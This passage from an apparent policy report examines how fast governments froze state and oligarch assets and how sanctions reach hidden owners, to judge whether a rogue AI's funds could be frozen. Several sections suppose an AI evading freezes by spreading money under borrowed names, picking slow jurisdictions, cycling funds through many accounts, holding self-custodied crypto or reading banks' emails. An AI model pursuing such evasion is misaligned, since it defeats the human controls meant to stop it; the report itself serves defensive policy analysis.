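The rouble's fall also reflected the war itself and the sanctions on Russia's commercial banks. Its recovery took place under controls that made roubles hard to sell, at a time when sanctions had reduced the imports for which Russians needed dollars. Neither movement therefore measures the effect of the freeze. Even so, the sequence shows that a state with its own laws and banks could do without much of its reserves in an emergency, whereas an AI could not order exporters to sell it their dollars.

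### Money already held and money still to come

A freeze does not stop the target from earning more money. In 2022 Russia exported goods worth nearly $600 billion, about twice the sum frozen. After paying for imports and its other foreign bills, it had a surplus of about $230 billion, roughly three quarters of the sum frozen.

The war helped to raise this income. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), the invasion sent oil and gas prices sharply higher. The coalition had frozen Russia's reserves, but many of its members continued to buy Russian fuel. To stop new money from building up, they would also have needed to cut those purchases, which was much more expensive for them than instructing a depository to freeze assets.

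The freeze did not end the war either. According to the same regulation, Russia attacked Ukraine with over 500 drones and missiles in a single night in November 2025, more than three and a half years after the freeze.

The freeze nevertheless probably constrained Russia. A government that gets through one emergency without $300 billion still lacks that money for the next. The money would have been especially useful in 2025, when, according to the Council of the European Union, Russia's growth slowed markedly and its public finances deteriorated, partly because oil prices had dropped. The Council expects that Russia would have spent any additional money directly on the war. The Council was justifying its own measure, but a government at war is unlikely to have left such a large sum unused.

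Russia's new earnings were also less useful as reserves. In April 2022 Bloomberg Línea reported that Russia had found nowhere new to invest, because the few countries that issue easily traded reserve currencies had joined the sanctions. It could hold renminbi or gold, but these were less convenient than dollars for supporting the rouble or paying foreign suppliers.

Russia also lost the return on its frozen money. Euroclear earned interest on frozen Russian assets of €821 million in 2022, €4.4 billion in 2023, €6.9 billion in 2024 and €5 billion in 2025, according to Interfax (2026). Some of this came from private Russian assets. *EU receives €1.4 billion in revenue from immobilised Russian assets* (EEAS, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the EU had received €8 billion of the profits on the central bank's cash. The G7 had also agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion, to be repaid from these profits,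 so Russia's reserves were helping to fund Ukraine's side of the war.

Russia's central bank argues that spreading its reserves across different currencies and gold reduced the damage. BOFIT (2022), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, valued the gold at $133 billion around the start of that year. By late 2025, gold made up more than 42% of Russia's $734.59 billion in reserves, according to VnExpress' *Russia’s gold reserves hit historic peak*. That is about $309 billion, so the gold, which the freeze missed, had gained about $175 billion, more than half the amount frozen. Nearly all of this gain came from the rising price of gold, since Russia had about 2,300 tonnes at both dates.

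A rogue AI's balance between savings and income could be quite different from Russia's. If it had stolen a large sum and had no way to earn more, a freeze could leave it without money for computing power. But if it had paying customers who did not know it was a rogue AI, it could open a new account and start earning again. A freeze would then have to reach each new account too.

### How the freeze has lasted

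The freeze began as an EU sanction that member states had to renew unanimously every six months, so any one government could have ended it by refusing. Brookings reports that Hungary and Slovakia, whose governments were sympathetic to Russia, regularly threatened to do so.

The Council changed this on 12 December 2025, when it adopted Regulation 2025/2600 by majority vote under Article 122 of the EU's founding treaty. That article allows emergency measures when the economy is in serious difficulty. The regulation bans "any direct or indirect transfer" of the central bank's assets or reserves. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the regulation has a separate legal basis from the sanctions, so the money would stay in place even if a member state blocked their renewal.

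Before the ban can end, Russia must stop the war and pay Ukraine enough in reparations to allow reconstruction without harming the EU's economy, and Russia's actions must no longer pose a serious economic risk to the EU. The Council must then amend the regulation, on a proposal from the Commission. The ban has no expiry date, but the Commission must review it by 31 December 2026 and every year after that.

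The regulation also protects the custodians. Courts and authorities in the EU may not enforce any decision that Russia obtains elsewhere because of the ban, and Russia cannot collect compensation in the EU for contracts that the ban has affected. The Council also widened the reporting duty. By March 2026, anyone who held or controlled the assets had to report who owned them and what kinds of assets they were, including any crypto-assets.

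Some lawyers doubt that the Council had the power to do this. *From Security to Economics* (2025), a post on the German constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, argues that the Council exceeded its powers by treating a foreign policy measure as economic policy. The objection is serious because choosing Article 122 let the Council avoid the unanimous vote that a foreign policy decision needs. The Council argues in the regulation that returning the money would pay for sabotage and prolong the war, causing economic damage inside the EU.

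Russia's central bank made the same point when it challenged the regulation at the EU's General Court in February 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU’s Indefinite Asset Freeze in European Court* (2026). It argues that the Council should have decided unanimously, and that the ban violates the bank's property rights, access to justice and immunity as a state institution. A win for the bank would not necessarily release the money, because the original 2022 ban would continue for as long as the member states renewed it.

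The central bank has had more success in Russian courts. On 16 July, Euroclear lost its appeal against the Moscow ruling of May 2026, according to its *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). Lawyers quoted by The Moscow Times think Russia could use the ruling to pursue Euroclear's assets in China, the United Arab Emirates or Kazakhstan. The credit rating agency Fitch considered the legal and liquidity risks to Euroclear Bank remote over the next 12 to 18 months.

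### The dispute over using the money

Keeping the assets frozen has been easier than agreeing to spend them. In 2025 the Commission proposed a "reparations loan", under which the EU would borrow the cash at Euroclear and lend it to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid it reparations. By then up to 90% of the assets had turned into cash, according to Caprile and colleagues, so the EU would not have needed to sell many bonds.

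Belgium opposed the plan. Lending out the cash would not cancel Euroclear's debt to the central bank, and Belgium feared that it could have to cover the payment if a court or a peace agreement then required Euroclear to pay Russia. Fortune (2025) reports that Belgium warned of economic, financial and legal risks and asked the other member states to share them. Belgian Prime Minister Bart De Wever had earlier said that confiscating the assets would be "an act of war".

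The EU gave way in December 2025 and decided to lend Ukraine €90 billion borrowed on the markets instead. When calls to use the assets resumed in the summer of 2026, Belgium again refused, and its defence minister, Theo Francken, was among those who rejected the idea, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Belgium rejects renewed calls to use frozen Russian assets to fund Ukraine*. In September the Commission was considering a new body that would take over about €200 billion of the assets, according to The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026). Moving the money out of Euroclear might reduce the risk to Belgium, though Euroclear's managers had said in 2025 that a similar transfer would amount to expropriation.

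There was still no agreement in early December 2026. *Вести счеты* (Фенин, 2026), an article in the pro-government Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported on 3 December that the Dutch foreign ministry had acknowledged a lack of progress. The assets were therefore still frozen, as they had been since 2022, and Russia could not use them or be sure of getting them back.

### Whether other central banks turned to gold

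Many people expected the freeze to make other governments wary of holding dollars and euros. A central bank that worries about sanctions has a reason to buy gold and store it at home, since gold was the largest part of Russia's reserves that the freeze didn't reach. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year in 2022, 2023 and 2024, about twice the average of the previous decade, according to the World Gold Council, an industry body.

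The timing fits the theory but doesn't prove that the freeze was the cause. Central banks had other reasons to prefer gold, since inflation was high in 2022 and rising interest rates had reduced the value of government bonds. Poland, the largest reported buyer in 2024, belongs to the EU and NATO and supports the sanctions. It had little reason to fear that its allies would freeze its reserves, though it had good reason to prepare for a crisis with Russia.

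Gold's share of reserves is a particularly unreliable measure because it rises whenever the price of gold does. Russia's share almost doubled between 2022 and late 2025 without significant purchases. China had strong reasons to worry about American sanctions and held nearly as much gold as Russia by then, but VnExpress reports that gold made up only 7.68% of its reserves.

There is less sign of a move away from Western currencies. Caprile and colleagues report that the Kyiv School of Economics found no evidence that the freeze had caused a lasting shift out of G7 currencies. They add that the euro's share of world reserves had stayed at about 20%. This might only mean that central banks had few good alternatives.

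The European Central Bank was more worried about confiscation than about the freeze. It warned that taking the assets could weaken confidence in the euro and discourage other central banks from holding it. Governments that had accepted a temporary freeze might react differently if the EU kept the money permanently, so the euro's steady share of reserves up to 2025 is not strong evidence that confiscation would be harmless.

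## How fast governments can freeze assets and how fast money can move

The United States issued its order 38 hours after the announcement about Russia's reserves, and most of that time fell on a weekend. Governments have sometimes acted faster, but even their fastest freezes took hours, and some kinds of money can now move in seconds.

### Iran, Libya and Afghanistan

On 4 November 1979, Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Ten days later, before dawn in Washington, officials learned that Iran planned to withdraw its deposits from American banks. President Carter signed Executive Order 12170 that morning. The regulations that followed put its effective time at 8:10 a.m., before most American banks had opened. The order blocked about $12 billion, including large deposits at the foreign branches of American banks.

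Iran made this easier by announcing the withdrawal before carrying it out. Carter also didn't have to wait for a court or a new law, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block property after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. He was the first president to use the act.

The Libyan freeze began with a White House meeting at 8:30 a.m. on Wednesday 23 February 2011, while Muammar Gaddafi's forces were attacking protesters. *Sanctions in 72 hours* (O'Harrow, Grimaldi and Dennis, 2011) describes how Treasury officials then worked almost without a break to prepare an order. President Obama signed it on Friday evening, about 60 hours after the meeting. The order, *Blocking Property and Prohibiting Certain Transactions Related to Libya* (2011), was based on the same 1977 act that Carter had used.

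Treasury officials spent much of that time finding the money. They quietly asked contacts at American banks to look for assets belonging to the Libyan government, Gaddafi, his family and their associates. Some officials reused a list of more than 400 Libyan people and organisations from sanctions that had ended in 2004. They hoped to freeze $100 million. At 2:22 p.m. on Friday, they learned by email that the banks had found more than $29.7 billion, most of it at a single bank.

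The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Libyan Sanctions Case Study* (2015) praises the program for blocking $30 billion within three days of Obama's order, though the banks had located nearly all of that sum before he signed it. The total blocked reached about $38 billion by late November.

The preparations were not completely secret. *United States Imposes Sanctions on Qadhafi Family and the Libyan Government* (Epstein, 2011) reports that the Treasury's financial intelligence office issued a notice the day before the order, and that the White House press secretary said just hours before it that officials were finalising sanctions. Even so, a Treasury official told reporters there was no evidence that Gaddafi or his agents had tried to withdraw money before the order (CBS News, *Feds*). Gaddafi was fighting an uprising at the time, and a target that was watching its bank accounts might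 have used those hours to move its money.

The United States, the United Nations and the European Union announced sanctions one after another between 25 and 28 February, according to Crowell & Moring's *Libya Sanctions Redux* (2011). The UN's first list covered Gaddafi and his inner circle. O'Harrow and colleagues report that the EU added Libya's central bank and state investment fund about two weeks after the American order. Unless a member state had acted on its own, Libya could legally have moved central bank money out of the EU during those two weeks.

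The United States acted faster still in the Afghan case because it needed no new order. Officials already had the authority, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports, since the Taliban had been under American sanctions for years. The Taliban took Kabul on Sunday 15 August 2021, and the American government decided that weekend to deny them the central bank's reserves, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Freezes Afghan Central Bank Assets*. The bank had $9.4 billion in reserves, of which about $7 billion was at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

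The United States began cutting off the Afghan central bank's supply of dollars before Kabul fell. Al Jazeera's *US freezes Afghan central bank's assets of $9.5bn* quotes the bank's acting head, Ajmal Ahmady, as saying that he learned on the preceding Friday that dollar shipments would stop. President Biden formally blocked the reserves almost six months later, in an executive order on 11 February 2022. In the meantime, nobody in Kabul could show that they had authority over the bank's account at the New York Fed, which gave the Fed a separate reason not to pay.

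| Target | Trigger | Action | Time between them | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | News of planned withdrawals, 14 November 1979 | Order in effect at 8:10 a.m. that day | A few hours | About $12 billion |
| Libya | White House meeting, 23 February 2011 | Order signed on the evening of 25 February | About 60 hours | $30 billion in three days, later $38 billion |
| Afghanistan | Fall of Kabul, 15 August 2021 | Decision to withhold reserves the same weekend | A day at most | About $7 billion |

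These times depend on which event one counts from. The Iranian freeze came ten days after the seizure of the embassy, and the Libyan freeze came about ten days after the first protests.

All three freezes were quick for much the same reasons. The owner was a state with accounts in its own name, so nobody had to investigate whose money it was. Most of the money was at American institutions, so the president could use emergency powers to freeze it without asking other governments. A rogue AI that spread its money over several countries under borrowed names would remove both advantages and leave governments with only their emergency powers.

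### From a signed order to a blocked account

An American order can bind banks from the moment it takes effect, but a bank can't obey it until its staff have heard about it and its computers have been updated. For an ordinary designation, OFAC first publishes the target's name, usually with other identifying details, on its website in files that software can read. The bank, or the company that supplies its software, then loads the new names into the bank's screening system.

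The system checks the names of all the bank's customers, and the names in payments as they pass through, against the list. It also looks for similar names, because exact matching would miss too much. For example, the Treasury spelled the Libyan leader's name "Qadhafi", while the Washington Post used "Gaddafi" and CBS used "Gadhafi". Most of the people the software flags are innocent, so an employee has to compare the other details before the bank decides whether it has found the target.

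A newly published name can take minutes or days to reach a bank's software. If the bank updates its list overnight, a name published in the morning may not arrive until the next day. Banks in the Libyan case had a much easier search because they were looking for a government they already knew as a client.

Once a bank confirms a match, it blocks the account. In the Libyan case, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General, banks held the money in interest-bearing accounts. They had ten business days to report what they had blocked, but OFAC did not record when the reports arrived. The auditors examined 284 reports that had entered OFAC's database more than 30 days after the bank acted. They could work out the date of receipt for only 109, of which 25 seemed to be late, one by most of a year.

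OFAC later showed that 13 of the 25 were not late. In ten cases, a bank had sent its report on time but to the wrong email address, and OFAC received the information more than 250 days after the bank had blocked the money. The auditors had picked reports that were slow to enter the database, so the figures don't show how often banks in general were late.

Late reports did not release any Libyan money. They would matter more against an AI with accounts at many banks, because investigators would want to know at once where each blocked account had been sending its money. If a report arrived ten business days later, the accounts that received the money would probably already be empty.

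### What "without delay" means

The United Nations Security Council can also require every member state to freeze a target's assets. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects countries to do so "without delay". An entry in a rulebook for financial firms, *Without delay*, defines the phrase as "ideally, within a matter of hours" of the UN's decision and gives the purpose as preventing the "flight or dissipation" of the money. India has set a limit of 24 hours, according to The Hindu's *Assets of those named by UNSC for terror funding to be frozen*.

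The hours to a freeze are counted from when the target is listed, and listing can itself be slow. For instance, the UN Security Council committee that lists members of al-Qaida and Islamic State normally gives the countries on the committee ten working days to object to a new name.

Most countries do poorly in assessments of how they apply UN sanctions on weapons of mass destruction. FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) reports that only 26 of 194 countries fully complied with the standard, while 89 complied partially or not at all. Only 16% received one of the top two ratings for how well their systems work in practice. The share was 45% among FATF's 38 members and 10% among the 156 countries that belong only to its regional bodies.

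These scores measure more than speed. A country can lose marks because its law omits some kinds of property, or because officials do not check whether banks obey. Some of the assessments are about ten years old. Even so, the scores give reason to doubt that a worldwide order would take effect everywhere within a day.

Newer assessments suggest wealthy countries have trouble too. FATF's *Austria's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) gives Austria a moderate rating, the second lowest of four, for both terrorist financing and weapons proliferation. FATF's *Italy's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* concludes Italy needs to make sure everyone applies new terrorist listings without delay.

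Part of Italy's problem is that banks in the EU generally follow EU lists, so officials in Brussels have to add each new UN name before the EU freeze applies, unless national law requires a freeze in the meantime. Greenbaum, Zeppieri and Carbone, in *FATF publishes mutual evaluation report on Italy*, list delays at this step among the weaknesses the assessors found.

An AI could look up these ratings and choose its banks accordingly. A country that usually took a week to act would be slow enough, even if it cooperated.

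### Stopping a payment without a sanctions listing

Authorities can stop a suspicious payment without putting anyone on a sanctions list. Most countries have a financial intelligence unit, which receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks, and many of these units can order a bank to suspend a payment. An EU directive that member states must put into national law by July 2027 will let their units suspend a transaction for up to ten working days and the use of an account for up to five.

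In Britain, a bank that suspects a payment involves criminal property risks prosecution if it goes ahead without consent from the National Crime Agency, so it has a reason to stop the payment before the government orders a freeze. The agency has seven working days to refuse consent. If it refuses, the bank must normally wait another 31 days, during which investigators can ask a court for a longer freeze.

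The power to suspend a payment works better than sanctions when the owner is unknown, because officials need only a suspicion about the money. If an AI stole $5 million and sent it to an account in the name of a small company, officials could hold the payment without knowing that an AI was behind it. But the suspension would end within days or weeks unless they found enough evidence for a court order.

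The FBI runs a similar procedure for fraud victims, called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. It usually starts when a victim realises that a transfer was fraudulent, asks their bank to recall it and files a complaint online. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, a special team checks whether the case qualifies and sends the details to a contact at the bank that received the money. The team then asks that bank to freeze the account, which the bank can refuse to do but has little reason to.

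In 2025 the team used the procedure in 3,900 cases, in which thieves tried to take $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million of this, or 58%, according to the FBI (2026). The rate was 61% for transfers within the United States. The remaining figures imply about 52% for transfers abroad, where more parties have to handle the request.

These rates probably overstate how well the procedure works, because they leave out frauds that victims reported too late or never reported. FinCEN (2026), the American financial intelligence unit, helps with transfers abroad by asking its foreign counterparts to stop them. It is most likely to succeed when someone reports the transfer within 72 hours. Since 2015 its program has helped stop $1.8 billion, and victims have recovered more than $1 billion.

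Stolen money is often still in the receiving account after a day or more, partly because thieves tend to rely on other people's bank accounts, and those people take time to act. In March 2025, for example, a home buyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI found that the account's owner was a victim of another scam, whom the thieves had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong, and its team froze the account. When a city government in Oregon sent $6 million to the same account the following month, the receiving bank recognised the problem and warned the sender's bank, which recalled the money.

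An AI that controlled the receiving accounts directly could move money onward without waiting for a confused stranger to visit a bank. The FBI's team can follow money to a second account and ask for another freeze there, but it must first learn where the money went. Human criminals who take over a victim's account already make this difficult by sometimes sending 50 or more transfers at once to accounts at several banks, and the FBI has to pursue each transfer.

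### How quickly money moves

Large payments between banks usually go through systems that central banks run. A transfer on one of these systems can be final within seconds, but only while the system is open. A slow freeze therefore relies heavily on closing hours to keep the money in place until it takes effect, as happened on the weekend before the order against Russia.

| Method | When it operates | Usual time to complete |
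|---|---|---|
| Fedwire, for large dollar payments | 22 hours a day on weekdays | Seconds or minutes |
| T2, for large euro payments | 2:30 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays | Seconds or minutes |
| Instant payments in euros | Always | Up to 10 seconds |
| Stablecoins on the Ethereum network | Always | About 12 seconds to be recorded, about 13 minutes to be final |
| Bitcoin | Always | About 10 minutes for a first confirmation, an hour for six |

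A stablecoin is a crypto token pegged to a currency, usually the dollar. Stablecoin and bitcoin transfers are recorded on shared electronic ledgers, and the recipient may wait for further entries to be sure that nobody can undo the payment. This wait makes bitcoin slower than a bank's instant payment, though it works just as well at night and on weekends.

Instant bank payments were once too small to matter much to asset freezes, but their limits have risen. The American RTP network has allowed up to $10 million per payment since 2025. In principle, a company could move $100 million in ten payments over a weekend, though many banks set lower limits for their customers. The Federal Reserve also proposed in 2024 to open Fedwire every day of the year. If large-value systems stopped closing at weekends, governments would lose the pause they used in February 2022.

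Securities take longer to move because trades take time to settle. An AI that expected a freeze would have good reason to keep its money in deposits or stablecoins, even though bonds earn more.

### Sanctions checks on instant payments

Before 2025, European banks often screened the payer's and recipient's names in an instant payment against sanctions lists. If the software found a similar name, the bank rejected the payment, because ten seconds was too short for an employee to review it. Most of these payments were harmless, and the rejections made the service unreliable.

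Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation, adopted in 2024, banks that offer instant euro payments must now check all their customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists. They must do this immediately after a new listing takes effect and at least once every calendar day. While a payment is under way, neither bank may screen the payer or the recipient against those lists again.

Suppose the EU adds a businessman named Novak to its sanctions list at noon. His bank must check its customers right away and block his account. It then refuses any payment to or from him. If he tries to pay a supplier, the supplier's bank does not need to recognise his name because it relies on Novak's bank to have done so.

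This works well as long as every bank runs the check quickly. If Novak's bank took an hour, he could use that hour to send money anywhere in the EU, and the recipient's bank would no longer be allowed to screen for his name. An hour is long enough for 360 consecutive ten-second payments, so an AI with enough accounts could pass the same money through hundreds of them.

The daily check would also miss an AI that had opened its account with a stolen identity.

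### Secrecy and acting at the same moment

Drafting a freeze order faster would do little against a target that can empty an account in ten seconds. The American government needed about 60 hours to prepare the Libyan order. Even if the same work took only six, an AI that learned of the plan at the start would have plenty of time to move its money. If the AI learned nothing until its accounts stopped working, the only harm from taking 60 hours would be that it could keep spending as usual in the meantime.

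The important interval is the time between the target's first warning and the last custodian blocking its money. This was more than a day in most countries for Russia, and about two weeks in the EU for Libya's central bank. A freeze on an AI's assets would have to bring it close to zero.

A refused payment could warn an AI of a freeze, just as a public announcement could. If the AI had money at 20 banks and one refused a payment, the AI could immediately try to empty its accounts at the other 19. So the banks would have to block the accounts together, at a time agreed in advance, and the government would publish its order afterwards. Officials could do the slow work before the block, such as asking banks what they held, as they did in the Libya case.

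FATF's standards already require countries to freeze assets without prior notice. Since 2001, American sanctions orders have usually stated that a warning would make the measures useless because people can move money instantaneously. In many countries, it is an offence for a bank to tell a customer that it has reported them as suspicious.

But secrecy gets harder as more people take part. The Libyan search involved a limited number of American banks, whereas an AI's money might be at dozens of firms in ten countries, some of which can't freeze assets until a parliament, court or cabinet agrees. The AI might also have broken into a bank's email and read the request. Officials could use phone calls or meetings instead, which would slow them down, but the delay would do less harm than a leak.

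Blocking many accounts at once would also affect some innocent customers, especially if investigators were unsure which accounts the AI controlled. Short suspensions would limit the harm. A business mistakenly locked out of its account for two days might miss its payroll, but sanctions that took months to lift would harm it much more.

None of this would help much if the AI never kept its money in one place for long. It could move its balance to new accounts every few hours without waiting for a warning, or pay for a year of computing power as soon as it had the cash. Moving money constantly risks scrutiny, because banks watch for accounts that receive large sums and immediately send them on. The AI could avoid that scrutiny by holding cryptocurrency under its own keys.

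## How well sanctions reach owners who hide their property

Russia's central bank held its reserves in its own name. The governments that froze them also sanctioned Russian businesspeople in the same months, but many of these people held their property through companies, trusts, relatives or nominees (people who lend their names to property that belongs to someone else). Banks and officials had to work out who the real owners were, and courts were still settling some disputes over ownership in 2026.

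### How much private wealth the coalition froze

In March 2022 the G7 countries, Australia and the European Commission set up the Russian Elites, Proxies, and Oligarchs (REPO) Task Force to trace the property of sanctioned Russians. Its members blocked more than $30 billion in about 100 days, according to the *Russian Elites, Proxies, and Oligarchs Task Force Joint Statement* (2022). By March 2023 the REPO Task Force (2023) put the total at more than $58 billion, about a fifth of the value of the central bank reserves that were frozen.

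More recent figures come from separate governments. The European Commission's *Sanctions against individuals, companies and organisations* puts private assets frozen in the EU at more than €28 billion. In Britain, holders had reported £28.7 billion to OFSI by May 2025, and *Freezing of Assets* (Livermore, 2026), a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question, still used that figure in March 2026. Switzerland, which is not a member of the task force, had frozen $10.2 billion by November 2026, according to RBC's *Объем замороженных в Швейцарии российских активов превысил $10 млрд* (2026). The three sums total roughly $80 billion at 2026 exchange rates, excluding assets frozen in the United States.

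These totals are rough. In the same review, OFSI also gives £22.5 billion for Russia, more than twice the previous year's £10.2 billion. The larger figure comes from reports that holders sent in as they froze assets, while the smaller one seems to come from OFSI's annual survey, in which holders value all frozen assets as of a single day. The deadline for the latest survey was 30 November, according to Mr. Sanctions' *September 30, 2026* (2026). Britain's list also includes Russian companies, so not all of the money came from personal fortunes.

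It is much harder to say how much there was to freeze. The best-known estimate of Russian private wealth abroad is in *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (2018), by the economists Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman. For about 25 years Russia had exported far more than it imported. A country that does this should build up foreign assets roughly equal to its surplus, but Russia's official statistics showed much less. The economists attributed most of the gap to money that rich Russians had moved offshore. They estimated this offshore wealth at about 75% of Russia's national income in 2015, or between $800 billion and $1 trillion. Such an estimate depends heavily on what the missing money earned and how much of it the owners spent.

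On those figures, the coalition froze about a tenth of Russian private wealth abroad. Much of the rest belonged to people whom no government had sanctioned, so the unfrozen share does not show how much the sanctions missed. In early 2023, Leven reported in *The confiscation protocol* that the 7.5 billion francs frozen in Switzerland were only 5% of Russian assets in Swiss banks, which implies a total of 150 billion francs. That total also includes the savings of Russians who were not sanctioned, whose accounts the banks had no reason to freeze.

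A fair test would compare the frozen sums with the foreign wealth of sanctioned people alone, but nobody has a good estimate of that wealth. Making one would require knowing what these people own in other names, which is what the authorities are trying to find out. When the EU searched for the central bank's money, it could see from Russia's own accounts that it had not found everything. Officials have no comparable record for private owners, so they could miss half the property without knowing it.

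### When a company counts as its owner's property

No government can list every company that a rich person owns, so sanctions law treats some unlisted companies as if they were on the list. The simplest version is the American one, OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, which blocks the property of any company in which blocked persons, alone or together, directly or indirectly own at least 50% (Paulsen, Maloney and Thibideau, *Sanctions 2026*, 2026).

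Suppose two listed businessmen own 30% and 25% of a shipping company, and an unlisted investor owns the other 45%. Together the listed owners have 55%, so an American bank must block all of the company's money, including the part that would have gone to the unlisted investor. If the second man owned only 15%, the total would be 45% and the rule would not apply.

OFAC applies the test at each link in a chain of ownership. If a listed man owns 50% of a holding company, the holding company is blocked. If the holding company owns 50% of a hotel, the hotel is blocked too, even though the man's share of its profits would be only 25%.

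A bank can apply this rule with a list of shareholders and some arithmetic. But the rule counts only ownership. If a listed man owns 40% of a company and makes all its decisions, the rule does not cover the company until OFAC lists it by name.

EU law covers control as well as ownership. The European Commission's *Asset freeze and prohibition to make funds and economic resources available* (2023) also adds up the shares of listed owners, so stakes of 30% and 25% count as 55%. If a listed person owns or controls a company, banks can presume that the person also controls its assets. The company can rebut this by showing that some or all of the assets are outside that person's control.

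In Britain, a freeze extends to a company if a listed person has more than 50% of its shares or votes, or could reasonably be expected to get the company to do what they want. OFSI does not add together the shares of different listed owners unless they act jointly or one controls the other's shares.

| | Share that counts as ownership | Listed owners with 30% and 25% | Control without a majority of shares |
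|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% or more | Blocked | Not covered by the rule |
| EU | 50% is enough to presume control | Frozen, unless the company rebuts the presumption | Covered |
| Britain | More than 50% | Frozen only if the owners act together or one has control | Covered |

The tests work quickly when the owner's shares are on record. On 17 December 2020 the EU listed a Belarusian man who owned half of EM System, a Lithuanian company, and two Lithuanian banks froze the company's money the next day. The company sued, and in March 2026 the court ruled that a 50% shareholding creates a presumption of control, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The assets of a company not included on the list* (2026). Global Sanctions' *EU Court of Justice judgment on ownership and control* (2026) adds that the company must have a chance to challenge that presumption.

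### Relatives and go-betweens

Control is harder to judge when a listed person has given property away. The Commission tells banks to consider how close the listed person and the new owner are, whether the new owner has an independent career, and how the transfer compares with earlier gifts. Suppose a man who usually gives his daughter €20,000 a year transfers €50 million of shares in his own company to her a month before the EU lists him. The transfer was legal when he made it, but a bank must freeze the shares if it has reasonable grounds to believe that he still controls them.

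The EU uses similar evidence to decide whether a company is acting on behalf of Russia's central bank. The European Commission considers the company's owners, its usual business, its past conduct, disclosures by third parties and factual evidence that the central bank gave the company directions. It adapted these criteria from a 2019 opinion about firms owned by sanctioned companies. Evidence of directions would often decide the matter, but a European bank would rarely have any. If an official in Moscow phoned instructions to a trading company abroad, the bank would see only an ordinary order from that company.

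Much of this evidence comes from the owner's past. Investigators can look up a businessman's marriage, former partners and the companies he used to run, but an AI that used a company would have few such ties.

### A change of beneficiary in March 2022

Trusts make ownership particularly hard to establish. The person who sets up a trust, called the settlor, hands property to a trustee, who manages it for the beneficiaries. The settlor no longer owns the property, and in many trusts the beneficiaries have no right to any of it until the trustee decides to give them something. A sanctioned settlor or beneficiary can therefore argue that none of the trust's property is theirs to freeze.

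Andrey Melnichenko, who made his fortune in fertiliser and coal, was the beneficiary of a trust in Bermuda until his wife replaced him in March 2022. Reuters reported that year that he had stepped aside the day before the EU sanctioned him. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Ownership and Control Criteria* (2026) places the change shortly before or after he was sanctioned, and another firm, Squire Patton Boggs, places it shortly after. The EU sanctioned his wife later in 2022.

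Italy froze an Italian company that the trust held indirectly. It also froze a yacht owned by a company controlled by a trust whose sole beneficiary was the wife. The Royal Gazette's *Freezing of assets held in Bermudian trusts backed by top EU court* identifies the yacht, which has been in Trieste since March 2022, as one built for Melnichenko. The companies went to court, pointing out that the terms of the trusts barred any transfer to sanctioned people and any control by them.

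An Italian court referred the dispute to the EU's highest court, along with one about a second Bermuda trust. The second trust's settlor had come off the list of beneficiaries before the EU sanctioned him in 2022, but Italy froze the trust's companies anyway. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Restrictive measures* (2026), it ruled in May 2026 that a freeze covers every form of power or influence over assets, even if the sanctioned person has no legal link to them. The freeze applies if the person can use the assets, benefit from them, dispose of them or influence the trustee's decisions.

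The judges also suggested signs of control to look for, including a needlessly complicated structure, a personal connection with the companies' directors, and a company set up or renamed shortly before sanctions began. Brick Court Chambers' *Sanctions and trusts* (2026) notes that a clause promising to obey sanctions does not settle who has control, partly because the people behind a trust can keep its terms private and change them later. The judges left the Italian court to decide who actually controlled the property.

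The change of beneficiary did not free the assets, but it caused years of argument. The sanctions also disrupted businesses. EuroChem, the fertiliser company Melnichenko founded, lost supplies and power in Antwerp and stopped production there until the Belgian authorities decided that the sanctions did not apply to the plant. Its Lithuanian plant also stopped after local banks froze its accounts in 2022, and the restrictions lasted until June 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU court signals limits of sanction reach in EuroChem case*. The family's personal assets were still frozen in 2026, and the family was challenging the sanctions.

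Melnichenko was an easy target in some ways, because he was famous, his yacht was enormous, and his own wife replaced him. Someone who had transferred property to an obscure associate years earlier would have left much less to find, and court cases cover only the arrangements that officials noticed. Alstadsæter, Collin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns Offshore Real Estate?*, mention some evidence that oligarchs with inside information restructured companies and gave wealth to relatives in the weeks before the invasion.

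Officials can also go too far. Lithuania put the company Inter Rao Lietuva on its national freeze list, though the EU had not listed it. According to Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice judgment on national lists of entities* (2026), one question in the case was whether officials could rely on politicians' general and informal control over Russian companies. *Putin's autocratic regime not enough to freeze assets of Russia-linked companies* (2026) reports that the court ruled in September 2026 that Russia's system of government does not justify a freeze by itself, and that the authorities need objective and solid evidence about the particular company.

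### What banks did outside the sanctioning countries

Even a fully identified asset can remain unfrozen if local authorities do not apply the order. Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch (2023), in *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses*, studied how this affects bank lending, using German regulatory data from 2002 to 2015, which covers eleven episodes of EU or UN financial sanctions.

The economists used a method called differences-in-differences. They measured how much lending to a country changed after sanctions on people or organisations there, then subtracted the change in lending to countries without new sanctions over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that changed lending everywhere, such as a financial crisis.

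Efing and colleagues found that banks in Germany reduced their lending to the sanctioned countries by about 37%, but the same banks' branches and subsidiaries abroad often increased theirs. These increases occurred both in countries that had not adopted the sanctions and in countries that had adopted them but had weak institutions and weak policies against financial crime.

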